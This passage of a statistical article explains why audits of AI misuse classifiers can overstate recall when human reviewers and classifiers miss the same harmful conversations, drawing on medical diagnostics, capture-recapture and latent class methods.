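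Reviewers are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. Players of a mobile game about airport security looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, they found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who sees fraud every day may therefore still overlook a request about biological weapons, which might appear once a year. The classifier may be weak on the same category, because rare harms provide few real training examples.

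#### Lapses and stricter judgments

The effect of rarity on the measured miss rate depends on why reviewers miss things. Some misses are momentary lapses. In *Error-prone states in visual search*, Wolfe and Choi (2025) discuss a simple task in which people look for a letter T among Ls and miss 5% to 10% of targets. Missing a target once did not generally make people more likely to miss it again, so the misses were mostly random. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

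Rarity can also make people demand stronger evidence before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "absent", by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to distinguish targets from other items did not change reliably. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower.

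Random lapses and stricter judgments both reduce reviewers' recall, but they affect the audit differently. Suppose the reviewers in the easy-and-hard example now recognise only 65% of harmful conversations. Random lapses could explain the drop. So could stricter judgments that lower recall from 95% to 80% on easy conversations and from 20% to 5% on hard ones.

| | Reviewers' recall | Classifier's measured recall | Classifier's misses that reviewers find |
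|---|---|---|---|
| No effect of rarity | 80% | 91% | 70 of 200 |
| Random lapses | 65% | 91% | 57 of 200 |
| Stricter judgments | 65% | 94% | 40 of 200 |

Random lapses leave measured recall unchanged because they affect the same proportion of every kind of conversation. Stricter judgments increase measured recall because they make reviewers miss three quarters of the hard conversations they used to recognise, but less than a sixth of the easy ones.

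These shifts may not occur in misuse review, or they could go the other way. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards "absent" when people learned after each answer whether they were right. They also cite experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without feedback, and gradually expanded a category as examples of it became rarer. Misuse reviewers sort conversations one at a time and may seldom learn whether a label was correct, so they might start to call more borderline conversations harmful. This would produce fewer misses but more false alarms. The 29 publications used letters, shapes, medical scans and other images, and their findings may not apply to reading conversations.

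The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. Becker and colleagues describe failed attempts, such as making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. In their own experiments, adding known targets to the task and telling people afterwards that a target had been present improved detection of real targets, but mostly those that resembled the added ones. If a company did the same with familiar kinds of misuse, its reviewers might catch more of those kinds but miss unfamiliar ones as often as before.

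### When people and models miss different things

The covariance can be negative if people and classifiers have different strengths. Suppose half of the harmful conversations require technical knowledge and half require an understanding of people. The classifier catches 95% of the technical half and 65% of the other half, while the reviewers do the reverse. Each has an overall recall of 80%, but their gaps in recall between the two halves have opposite signs, so the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.30 × (−0.30) = −0.0225. In 1,000 harmful conversations, they both miss about 18, instead of the 40 expected if their errors were independent. Human review is therefore a better safeguard than it would be with independent errors, and the classifier's measured recall, at 77%, slightly understates its true recall.

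Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in data from an experiment where researchers deliberately planted errors in programs. The same calculation for Knight and Leveson's programs gave a positive correlation. Littlewood and colleagues call the first case "rather a contrived one" and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real system without measuring it.

A small amount of harmful material that neither the classifier nor the reviewers can recognise may also outweigh the benefit of their different strengths. Suppose both miss the same 100 of the 1,000 harmful conversations, and the other 900 divide evenly into technical and social ones, with the same recall on each as before. The classifier's true recall is then 72%, but its measured recall is still 77%, so the audit now overstates how much harm the classifier catches.

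## Which items are reviewed, and which are reviewed twice

A company can't afford to have people read a million conversations, so it has to choose which ones they read. This choice can distort the measured miss rate even if the reviewers never make a mistake. The company might have them read only the conversations the classifier flagged, or also the unflagged ones with the highest scores. It might pay for a second review only where the classifier and the first reviewer disagreed. Each of these rules saves a lot of work but can hide misses.

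### Reviewing only what the classifier flagged

In the invented audit, the classifier flags 800 conversations, all of them harmful. Reviewers who read only those 800 can check for false alarms, but they never see the 200 harmful conversations that the classifier missed. If the company calculated recall from the flagged conversations alone, it would get 100%, as it would for any other classifier that flagged at least one harmful conversation.

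Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors often order an invasive confirming test only for patients whose first test was abnormal, so they know little about the illnesses that the first test missed. Begg and Greenes published a method of correcting for this bias in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008) illustrate it with an invented cancer scan in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*.

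| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 400 |
| Patients who had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Cancers found by biopsy | 50 | 5 |

Doctors biopsied 75 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and 40 of the 400 with normal scans. They found 50 cancers in the first group and 5 in the second, which suggests a sensitivity of 91%. But this figure doesn't account for the different biopsy rates. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 67 cancers among patients with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans. The scan therefore detected about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

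Precision, the share of positive results that are right, needs no such correction if the test result alone determines who gets the confirming test, as *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains. It can become biased if other information also affects who gets that test. For example, a company that reviewed only the flagged accounts that other users had complained about would probably overstate its classifier's precision too.

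Researchers have often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had unrecognised verification bias. Another review found it in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

The correction requires some verified negatives, and it is unreliable when they include few missed cases. If the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. It would be 87% with one cancer and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers cite a study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had found no missed cases. One missed case would have reduced it to 70%. In their simulations of a 5,000-person screening study in which 10% had the confirming test, the corrected results were about as precise as those of a fully verified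 study of 100 people.

Reviewing only flags also means that developers hear about false alarms but not misses. Similarly, in computer security, analysts who get too many false alarms from a detection rule add an exclusion to it. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied nine years of changes to a large public collection of such rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. Many of the exclusions were probably sensible. The counts don't show whether any of them hid real attacks, and a team that reviewed only alerts would have no way to find out.

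### What a random sample found on Bluesky

A random sample avoids verification bias because the classifier's verdict doesn't affect which items people read. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, used one to audit Bluesky, a social network that publishes a log of its moderation decisions. They took 1,000 posts that the moderation service had given a harm label, such as "threat" or "porn", and another 1,000 at random from everything posted in 2025. Two of the researchers judged each post by Bluesky's policies, and a third broke ties.

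They agreed with the service on 83.7% of the labelled posts. They found 27 harmful posts in the random sample, but the service had labelled only six of them, a recall of 22%. A review of only the labelled posts would have missed the other 21.

The service's recall depended heavily on whether software or human moderators applied the label. Software handles most sexual and graphic images, and it had labelled six of the ten harmful posts of that kind. Human moderators handle rudeness, intolerance and threats, usually after someone reports a post. They had labelled none of the other 17 harmful posts.

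With only 27 harmful posts, the 95% interval for recall runs from 11% to 41%. The researchers read each post without the surrounding thread, and people disagree about what counts as rude, so another team might have counted more or fewer than 27. The count also omits any harmful post that both the service and the researchers missed, and random sampling doesn't prevent this. Harmful posts made up 2.7% of the random Bluesky sample. AI misuse is probably far rarer, which makes the method much harder to apply.

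### Sampling by the classifier's own score

An auditor can have reviewers start with the highest-scoring unflagged conversations to find more misses per hour. The reviewers will see many borderline cases but not the disguised virus question, which the classifier scored at 0.04. When a classifier is confidently wrong about a harmful conversation, it gives the conversation a low score, which puts it near the bottom of the list.

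Singh and colleagues' data give some idea of how many misses lie far from the threshold. They searched for unlabelled images that resembled ones Bluesky had labelled, ran them through a close copy of its automated system and found 36 harmful ones that the service had missed. Of these, 22 scored fairly close to a threshold. The other 14 were not close on any score that Bluesky's rules use, so an auditor working down from the threshold would probably not have reached them. The share of misses far from a threshold may be larger in ordinary traffic, because the images in this sample were chosen for their resemblance to material the service had already caught.

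Suppose 50 of the 200 misses in the invented audit are among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations, and the other 150 are among the remaining 989,200. Reviewers who never make mistakes read the 10,000 and find the 50. If the company assumes there are no other misses, it will report a recall of 800/850, or 94%, when the true figure is 80%.

The auditor can correct this by giving every unflagged conversation a known chance of review and weighting each miss by one divided by that chance. Begg and Greenes's correction likewise counted each cancer found among patients with a normal scan as ten, because one in ten of those patients had a biopsy. In the invented audit, the reviewers could also read a random 10,000 of the 989,200 lower-scoring conversations and count each miss among them as about 99.

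| Misses found in the random 10,000 | Chance of this result | Estimated misses in total | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 | 94% |
| 1 | 33% | 149 | 84% |
| 2 | 25% | 248 | 76% |
| 3 | 13% | 347 | 70% |
| 4 or more | 7% | 446 or more | 64% or less |

Over many audits, the estimated number of misses would average 200, which is correct. But a company that runs one audit gets only one of the results in the table. More than a fifth of the time, it will find no misses in the random part and report 94%, the same figure it would have reported without reading those conversations.

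The remedy is to read many more low-scoring conversations. If the reviewers read 200,000 of them, they would find about 30 misses, each counting as roughly five, and the estimated recall would usually fall between 76% and 84%. At a minute per conversation, one person would need well over a year of work to read them all.

Weighting can't correct for conversations that have no chance of review, for instance because the auditor excludes every score below 0.1. It also can't correct for harm that reviewers read but fail to recognise. With shared errors, the reviewers in the invented audit recognise only 40 of the 200 misses, so the weighted estimate would approach 40 however many conversations they read.

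### Looking again only at disagreements

After the classifier and the reviewers have judged every conversation, the company may pay an expert to settle the cases where they disagree. This is cheap because they disagree on only 80 conversations in a million in the audit with shared errors. The table assumes that the expert is always right.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements the expert settles | 320 | 80 |
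| Shared misses nobody rereads | 40 | 160 |
| Measured recall before | 640/800 = 80% | 760/800 = 95% |
| Measured recall after | 800/960 = 83% | 800/840 = 95% |
| True recall | 80% | 80% |

When the errors were independent, the company's original figure was right, and a perfect expert's corrections made it wrong. The expert correctly credited the classifier with 160 detections that the reviewers had missed. But nobody added the 40 harmful conversations that both the reviewers and the classifier had missed, so the total of 960 is too low. When the errors were shared, the original figure was already far too high, and the expert's corrections barely changed it.

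As long as the classifier and the reviewers raise no false alarms in common, the result of perfect adjudication is

measured recall = true recall / (1 − share of harmful conversations that both missed).

For shared errors this gives 0.80/(1 − 0.16) = 0.95. The divisor is never greater than 1, so measured recall is never below true recall. The two are equal only if there are no shared misses, and finding shared misses requires rereading at least a sample of the items on which the reviewer and classifier agreed.

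Even a useless second opinion would make the classifier look better. Suppose the company settles the 320 disagreements in the independent-error audit by tossing a coin. Of the 160 conversations that only the classifier flagged, 80 are now labeled "harmful" and count as successes. Of the 160 that only the reviewers marked, 80 become "harmless" and no longer count as misses. Measured recall rises from 80% to 720/800, or 90%. Agreement cannot fall, because a second opinion that supports the reviewers changes nothing and one that supports the classifier removes a disagreement.

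Settling disagreements is still useful for other purposes. In the version of the audit where reviewers wrongly mark 999 harmless conversations as misuse, measured recall is 42%, and an expert who reads the 1,079 disagreements can correct all 999 of those labels. Settling disagreements also allows a fairer comparison between two versions of a classifier. In the earlier example, a retrained version caught 100 of the 160 shared misses, but its measured recall stayed at 95% and its measured precision fell to 84%. An expert who settled the disagreements would confirm all 900 of its flags, which would return precision to 100% and bring recall to 900/940, or 96%. The company would then at least see that the new version was better.

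### Discrepant analysis in medicine

Medical researchers call this practice discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. If a new test is better than the established one, the infections that only the new test detects look like false positives. A further test on the disputed samples can show which infections are real, and it costs far less than retesting everyone. In *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department*, for example, researchers used another method to settle the disputed results of a DNA test, which raised the test's measured sensitivity from 93.6% to 94.5% and its specificity from 88.6% to 93.6%.

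Critics argued that the method overstates accuracy in most situations. According to Subtil and colleagues, they also called it unscientific because the new test helps determine the answers researchers use to judge it. Patients get a further test only if the new and old tests gave different results.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, sided with the critics. In draft guidance, it called discrepant resolution alone inadequate for reliably assessing a new test against an imperfect standard, according to the Gray Sheet's *IVD Study Designs Warrant Consultation With CDRH Staff*. The final version, *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, came out in 2007 with an appendix on the problems of the practice. Researchers still use discrepant resolution. The recent *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain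 reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* investigated 62 disputed results, after which the panel's agreement with positive reference results rose to 95.3%.

Subtil and colleagues found that discrepant analysis can nevertheless be the best of the simple methods. They add a second reference test, as accurate as the first, to the example described earlier, in which the new test detects 90% of infections and the reference test only 60%. Their formulas give these estimates of the new test's sensitivity:

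| Method | Independent errors | As many shared misses as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with one reference test | 56% | 61% |
| Use the second reference test to settle disagreements | 94% | 98% |
| Count people as infected only if both reference tests are positive | 85% | 95% |

In the right-hand column, the new test shares misses with the first reference test but not with the second. Comparison with a single reference test gives poor estimates in both columns because that test produces many false positives. Discrepant analysis removes most of them and gives the most accurate estimate when errors are independent. When the new test and the first reference test share many misses, counting only people who are positive on both reference tests is more accurate. The equivalent in a misuse audit is to have an expert reread everything the reviewers marked harmful, whether or not the classifier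 flagged it.

These results support discrepant analysis less strongly for misuse classifiers. Subtil and colleagues assume that the test that settles disagreements errs independently of the other two, but a company's expert may have the same training and taxonomy as its reviewers. Subtil and colleagues also consider overstating accuracy ethically more serious than understating it in medicine. The same is true of a safeguard, because a company that believes its classifier catches 98% of misuse has little reason to improve it.

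### Correcting labels made by people and models

Researchers who use language models to sort documents face the same choice. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Correcting disagreements between noisy human-annotated data and predictions* presents a simulation with 100 documents whose correct labels are known. Two simulated people label every document, each with an 80% chance of being right, and a third settles their disagreements. One simulated model has an 84% chance of being right on each document, and another has a 76% chance.

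| | Better model | Worse model |
|---|---|---|
| True recall | 81% | 77% |
| Recall measured against the human labels | 63% | 63% |
| Recall after correcting disagreements with the true answers | 81% | 79% |

When a fourth simulated person settled the worse model's disagreements instead, the model's measured recall was 80%. The institute concludes that human labels understate how well models perform and that correcting the disagreements overstates it.

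The first effect is obvious in the table, but the second is barely visible, and the better model's recall is not overstated. A single run with 100 documents is too small to settle the matter. The average result can be calculated from the simulation's settings, in which a fifth of the documents are relevant. For the better model, true recall is 84%, recall against the human labels is 62%, and recall after correction is 86%. The overstatement is small because the simulated people and models make their errors independently. It would be larger if they tended to miss the same documents.

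In *AI Security Leaderboard*, an evaluation of AI safeguards, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared an automated evaluator's verdicts on 600 responses with a human labeller's. Reviewers then relabelled only the 84 responses on which the two had disagreed, without seeing the earlier verdicts. This lowered the evaluator's measured miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6%, but the other 516 responses kept their original labels.

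## Why the labels alone cannot reveal how many misses are shared

An auditor can find the cases where the labels disagree and have someone settle them. Shared misses produce no disagreement, so the auditor may hope to estimate their number statistically. In the invented audit with shared errors, the auditor has four counts from which to make that estimate.

| | Reviewers mark harmful | Reviewers mark harmless |
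|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags | 760 | 40 |
| Classifier passes | 40 | 999,160 |

Suppose an expert rereads the 840 conversations that at least one side marked harmful and confirms that all of them are harmful. The other 999,160 are a mix of harmless conversations and shared misses in unknown proportions.

### Two explanations for one table

At least two very different situations produce exactly these counts.

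| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 842 | 1,000 |
| Recall of the classifier, and of the reviewers | 95% | 80% |
| Both catch | 760 | 760 |
| Only the classifier catches | 40 | 40 |
| Only the reviewers catch | 40 | 40 |
| Neither catches | 2 | 160 |

If the errors are independent and each side catches 95% of 842 harmful conversations, both catch 842 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 760. The other explanation adds 158 harmful conversations that are too well disguised for either side to recognise. Neither side flags them, so they only add to the count of conversations that both sides passed, where they have the same labels as harmless ones.

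A larger audit would not distinguish between the two explanations, because ten times as many conversations would give about ten times as many in every cell. The current table is consistent with any number of shared misses from zero to 999,160. Without further assumptions, it shows only that the classifier's true recall is at most 800/840, or 95.2%.

### Capture–recapture

Biologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. Suppose they net 800 fish, mark them and put them back. Later they net another 800 and find marks on 760 of them, or 95%. If marked fish are as easy to catch as unmarked ones, about 95% of all the fish in the lake have marks. The 800 marked fish are then 95% of the total, which must be 800/0.95 = 842. The general formula is

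estimated total = first catch × second catch / number caught both times.

In the audit, the classifier's flags are the first catch and the reviewers' positive labels are the second. The estimate is 800 × 800 / 760 = 842 harmful conversations. The classifier and the reviewers together found 840, so the estimate implies that only about two were missed by both, but the true number is 160.

This formula is called the Lincoln–Petersen estimator. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) notes that real data often violate its assumption of independence. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies related methods to deaths in Gaza, lists four assumptions behind the classic version. The first two are that the population does not change between catches and that nobody confuses one individual with another.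 A misuse audit meets both, because the conversations are fixed and each has its own identifier. The other two are that every individual has the same nonzero chance of being caught and that the two catches are independent. The last two assumptions fail if some conversations are hard for both the reviewers and the classifier to recognise as misuse.

Epidemiologists use capture-recapture to count groups that nobody can list in full, such as people who inject drugs. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) describes how the lists used in this method can depend on each other. Death certificates and hospital records, for example, both tend to include the more severe cases of cancer, so they overlap more than independent lists would and the estimated total is too low. Two clinics that serve different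 districts have lists that hardly overlap, which makes the estimate too high.

Two lists give three counts, which are just enough to estimate the total and the recall of each list. *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) points out that this leaves no data to estimate the dependence between the lists, so the independence assumption cannot be verified. One remedy it describes is to divide the population by characteristics such as age, sex and region, and assume independence only within each group.

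Applying the formula to each group separately can work very well. In the earlier example with 800 easy and 200 hard conversations, the classifier and the reviewers caught 730 in common, so the formula gives a total of 877 instead of 1,000 when applied to all the conversations at once. Applied to each group separately, it gives the correct totals of 760 × 760 / 722 = 800 easy conversations and 40 × 40 / 8 = 200 hard ones. But the auditor has to know which of the detected conversations belong to the hard group. The company can look up a conversation's language or length, but it has no record of how well a user disguised a request. The method also fails for a group in which neither the classifier nor the reviewers catch anything, like the 158 disguised conversations, because the formula becomes 0 × 0 / 0.

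#### Assuming a limit on the dependence

Sun and colleagues suggest replacing the assumption of independence with a weaker one about how strong the dependence could be. They measure it with an odds ratio. In the audit, this is the odds that reviewers recognise a harmful conversation the classifier flagged, divided by the odds that they recognise one it missed. With independent errors the ratio is 1. The number of unseen conversations is then

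unseen = odds ratio × classifier only × reviewers only / both.

In the audit, the number of shared misses is the odds ratio multiplied by 40 × 40 / 760, which is about 2.1 times the odds ratio. An auditor who is confident that the ratio lies between 1 and 10 can conclude that there are between 2 and 21 shared misses and that true recall is between 93% and 95%.

The true odds ratio in the invented audit is 76, so this auditor would be wrong, but could not tell from the table that 76 is a better estimate than 10. Reviewers recognise 760 of the 800 flagged conversations, odds of 19 to 1, but only 40 of the 200 missed ones, odds of 1 to 4. A modest number of conversations that neither the reviewers nor the classifier can recognise is enough to produce a ratio this high.

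Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, found the same difficulty in studies of animals that vary in how easy they are to detect. Reasonable models of that variation can predict almost identical data from populations of very different sizes, so researchers cannot tell which model is right even from a very large sample.

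### Latent class models

The simple capture–recapture formula assumes that every positive label is correct. Latent class models also allow for false alarms. They treat each item's true status as hidden, or latent, and use the pattern of agreement between raters to estimate the base rate and each rater's recall and false-alarm rate.

*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) counts the unknowns to determine when error rates can be estimated from labels alone. Two raters can produce four combinations of verdicts, but the four counts must add up to the number of items, so only three carry separate information. The five unknowns are the base rate, each rater's recall and each rater's false-alarm rate. Many sets of values therefore fit the data equally well, which statisticians call non-identifiability.

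Each additional rater doubles the number of possible label combinations but adds only two unknowns. The last column of the table includes a covariance among harmful items for each pair of raters, to allow for dependence between them.

| Raters | Independent counts | Unknowns if errors are independent | Unknowns with covariances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 15 |

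Three raters are enough if their errors are independent. A model that includes covariances between misses needs at least four raters to have enough counts, and it still leaves out shared false alarms. Having enough counts is necessary but may not be sufficient, because the extra counts may not contain the missing information.

Dawid and Skene (1979) described the best-known way to fit such a model in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They wanted to estimate how often observers make mistakes in a patient's record when nobody knows the true answer. The procedure can start from the majority verdict on each item. It calculates each rater's error rates against those verdicts, then uses the error rates to recalculate how likely each item is to be harmful, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate. It repeats both steps until the results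 stop changing.

In the basic version, a rater who agrees with the others appears accurate. Suppose the three raters, a classifier and two people, never raise false alarms and make independent errors. The classifier's recall is then the share it flags of the conversations that both people marked. If some conversations are easier than others, those that both people marked are mostly easy, and the classifier's recall on them overstates its overall recall. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2006) derives the full formulas for three tests and concludes that they "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails.

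#### A second population instead of a third rater

Hui and Walter estimated error rates with only two tests by applying both to two populations with different rates of disease. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, there are six unknowns and six independent counts to estimate them from. The two tests' errors must still be independent, which Hui and Walter considered reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test.

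The method was tried on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using results from 555 people in an American school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium. It estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of infections. Among 362 sanatorium patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The method therefore worked well here, even though both tests looked for a reaction in the skin.

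Hui and Walter's method would not work for the invented audit. Suppose the company finds traffic with ten times as much misuse and the same mix of easy and disguised conversations. In a million of these conversations, the classifier and the reviewers both catch 7,600 harmful ones, and each alone catches another 400. Independent errors would imply 8,421 harmful conversations, and shared errors 10,000. Both explanations still fit the counts exactly, and the method's formulas would give a recall of 95% for both the classifier and the reviewers.

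#### Harm that no rater recognises

A third rater may not help either. Suppose the company adds a second team of reviewers who, like the first team and the classifier, catch 95% of the 842 recognisable conversations and none of the 158 disguised ones. All three raters catch 722 conversations, each pair catches another 38 that the third rater misses, and each rater catches two that the others miss. Independent errors would produce the same counts if there were only 842 harmful conversations. The model would therefore fit perfectly and estimate that the raters had together missed almost nothing, when they had missed 158 conversations. Adding a fourth rater with the same weakness would make the estimate look even more reliable.

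A rater with different abilities gives the auditor more evidence, but the labels still can't show whether that rater is right. Suppose the third rater is a specialist who also recognises 79 of the 158 disguised conversations. The specialist alone then marks 81 conversations instead of two. Because the other two raters both passed these conversations, a latent class model can explain the extra 79 equally well as false alarms among almost a million harmless conversations. The auditor would have to read them to find out that the specialist was right.

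### Building the dependence into the model

A statistician can treat the covariance as another unknown instead of assuming independence. With only two raters, there are already too many unknowns to estimate from the labels alone, so the statistician has to add prior assumptions about the covariance, the base rate or the raters' accuracy. Dendukuri and Joseph took this approach with the two tests for intestinal worms. They warn that with fewer than four tests, the results depend strongly on the prior assumptions, however large the sample.

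The audit table shows how much the assumed covariance matters. If the reviewers raise no false alarms, a covariance of zero implies 842 harmful conversations and a recall of 95%. A covariance of 0.05 implies 895 and a recall of 89%, and the true covariance of 0.12 implies 1,000 and a recall of 80%. Even knowing the exact covariance doesn't settle the total, because 0.12 is also consistent with 5,333 harmful conversations, of which the reviewers and the classifier each catch only 15%. The auditor needs some other reason to dismiss that possibility.

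Dendukuri and Joseph's method corrects for the dependence if researchers know its strength precisely beforehand. Otherwise, it typically gives wider intervals, which rightly reflect their uncertainty. An auditor who is unsure whether the covariance is 0 or 0.12 should not report recall to the nearest percentage point.

With more raters, the auditor can compare models that make different assumptions about the dependence and choose the one that fits best, but this may also fail. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, show that assuming the wrong kind of dependence can bias the estimates, and that with few tests (here, raters), measures of fit may not distinguish the right model from the wrong one.

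Data on melioidosis, a bacterial infection, illustrate the problem. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) reanalyses the results of five tests on 320 patients with fever in Thailand and compares models in which the four blood tests could depend on each other.

| Where the model allows dependence | Estimated sensitivity of culture | 95% interval |
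|---|---|---|
| Infected patients only | 60% | 52–69% |
| Uninfected patients only | 74% | 59–97% |
| Both | 67% | 57–79% |

The model that allowed both kinds of dependence fitted best, but the other two fitted almost as well. The three models' estimates differed by up to 14 points, although all used the same test results.

According to the US National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd later found that the choice of model matters much less if researchers know the true status of even a small percentage of cases. In a misuse audit, the auditor would need to know the true status of some conversations from a source other than the classifier and the reviewers.

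### Simulations for and against the corrections

Researchers disagree about how much harm comes from wrongly assuming independence. In simulations, they choose the true values themselves, so they can check the estimates directly.

Keddie and colleagues simulated 1,000 studies of 500 people, half of them infected. Four similar tests tended to miss the same infections, and a fifth test was independent of them. When a model wrongly treated all five as independent, its estimates of sensitivity were still close to the truth on average. But its 95% intervals for the four similar tests' sensitivity contained the true value in only about 80% of simulations, and those for the fifth test's specificity did so in only 8%.

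The model underestimated the fifth test's specificity, probably because it counted infections that only this test had found as false alarms. If four reviewers with the same training disagree with a classifier, the classifier's correct flags could be counted as false alarms in the same way. Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for dependence among infected people even when researchers are unsure that it exists, because this reduces precision only slightly. They also found that wrongly assuming independence was still much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect, as an auditor does when taking reviewers' labels as the truth.

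The simpler corrections described earlier, which require knowing the reviewers' accuracy, can also fail when harm is rare. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* found that one such method worked well when errors were independent and the disease was moderately common. When only 1% or 2% of people had the disease, the method could produce impossible results, including average sensitivities in the trillions.

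The method subtracts the expected number of false alarms from the reference test's positive results, then divides by what is left. In the version of the invented audit with false alarms, reviewers mark 1,799 conversations as harmful, 999 of them wrongly. With the correct false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the method estimates the classifier's recall at 95%, which is still too high because of the shared misses. If the auditor instead assumes a rate of 0.15%, an error of one conversation in 2,000, the expected number of false alarms rises to 1,500 and the corrected recall is a meaningless 254%.

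The simulations in *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* are more encouraging. Ignoring dependence generally caused little bias in them, and where there was bias, a model that included a covariance worked well.

These findings are compatible because the size of the bias depends on how much items differ in difficulty. In the earlier example, where easy and hard conversations differed only mildly, the classifier and the reviewers both caught 650 of the same conversations, so capture–recapture estimates a total of 985, close to the true 1,000. The method does badly in the main audit because neither the classifier nor the reviewers can catch some conversations. The auditor can't tell from the labels which situation applies, so the reassuring simulations help only if the auditor has some other reason to believe that little of the misuse is completely disguised.

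### Why more reviewers may add little

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) prove in *JABER* that asking more people to check a doubtful label, as companies often do, can fail however many people check it. In their model, reviewers see an existing label and confirm or reject it, and any shared bias pushes them all in the same direction.

Suppose a conversation is labeled "harmless", and the label is as likely to be right as wrong. Unbiased reviewers confirm a correct label 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Ten reviewers check the label, and eight confirm it. If their judgments are independent, each confirmation multiplies the odds that the label is right by four, and each rejection divides them by four. With six more confirmations than rejections, the odds are 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1, and an auditor will be almost certain that the conversation is harmless.

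Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the reviewers share a bias, for instance because none of them knows any laboratory science, and that this bias would make them confirm a wrong "harmless" label as often as a right one, 80% of the time. Before anyone checks, there is a 40% chance (0.5 × 0.8) that the label is right and there is no bias, and a 10% chance (0.5 × 0.2) that it is wrong and there is a bias. Reviewers would confirm the label at the same rate in both cases, so their checks can't change the four-to-one ratio between them. The label is about 80% likely to be right after ten checks, and that would still be about 80% after a thousand.

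The two situations are completely indistinguishable only if the bias has exactly the right strength. If it is slightly stronger or weaker, repeated checks provide information, but so slowly that a company may run out of money before it can tell the two apart. Yang and colleagues also show that a fresh label can help where another check can't, provided the bias affects fresh labels differently. That may not be the case if the fresh label comes from a reviewer who also knows no laboratory science.

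Their system uses these results to determine when to stop checking and try something else. In simulations where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, it reduced the combined cost of checks and errors by an average of 4.65% compared with a simpler method. But using it requires knowing how strongly each bias affects each kind of review, which is much of what an auditor would be trying to find out.

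#### Nine models and two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independent information a panel of language models provides. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer for each of the 1,000 items.

All nine models were wrong on the same 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. If the models had the same individual error rates but made independent errors, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time.

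Kohli summarises the overlap with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = number of raters / (1 + (number of raters − 1) × average correlation of errors).

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would count as only 2.6. In the invented audit, the errors of the classifier and the reviewers have a correlation of 0.75, so by the same formula the two together count as about 1.1 votes.

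Two more sophisticated ways of combining the verdicts, Dawid and Skene's method and a vote weighted by accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent models, even when Kohli supplied the correct answers. Even when all nine models agreed, as they did on 319 items, about 9% of their answers were wrong.

The tasks were not about misuse, and people often disagree about such sentences. The panel also included older models such as GPT-4o, but newer ones may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even if they came from different companies. A company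 that replaces one reviewing model with several better ones may therefore get more accurate labels, but not many more independent opinions.

### Measuring dependence where the truth is known

If the auditor has some items of known status, the dependence is easy to measure. One measure is error consistency, which Kim and colleagues trace to a 2020 paper by Geirhos and colleagues. It is kappa applied to whether each rater is right instead of to the labels themselves:

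error consistency = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share).

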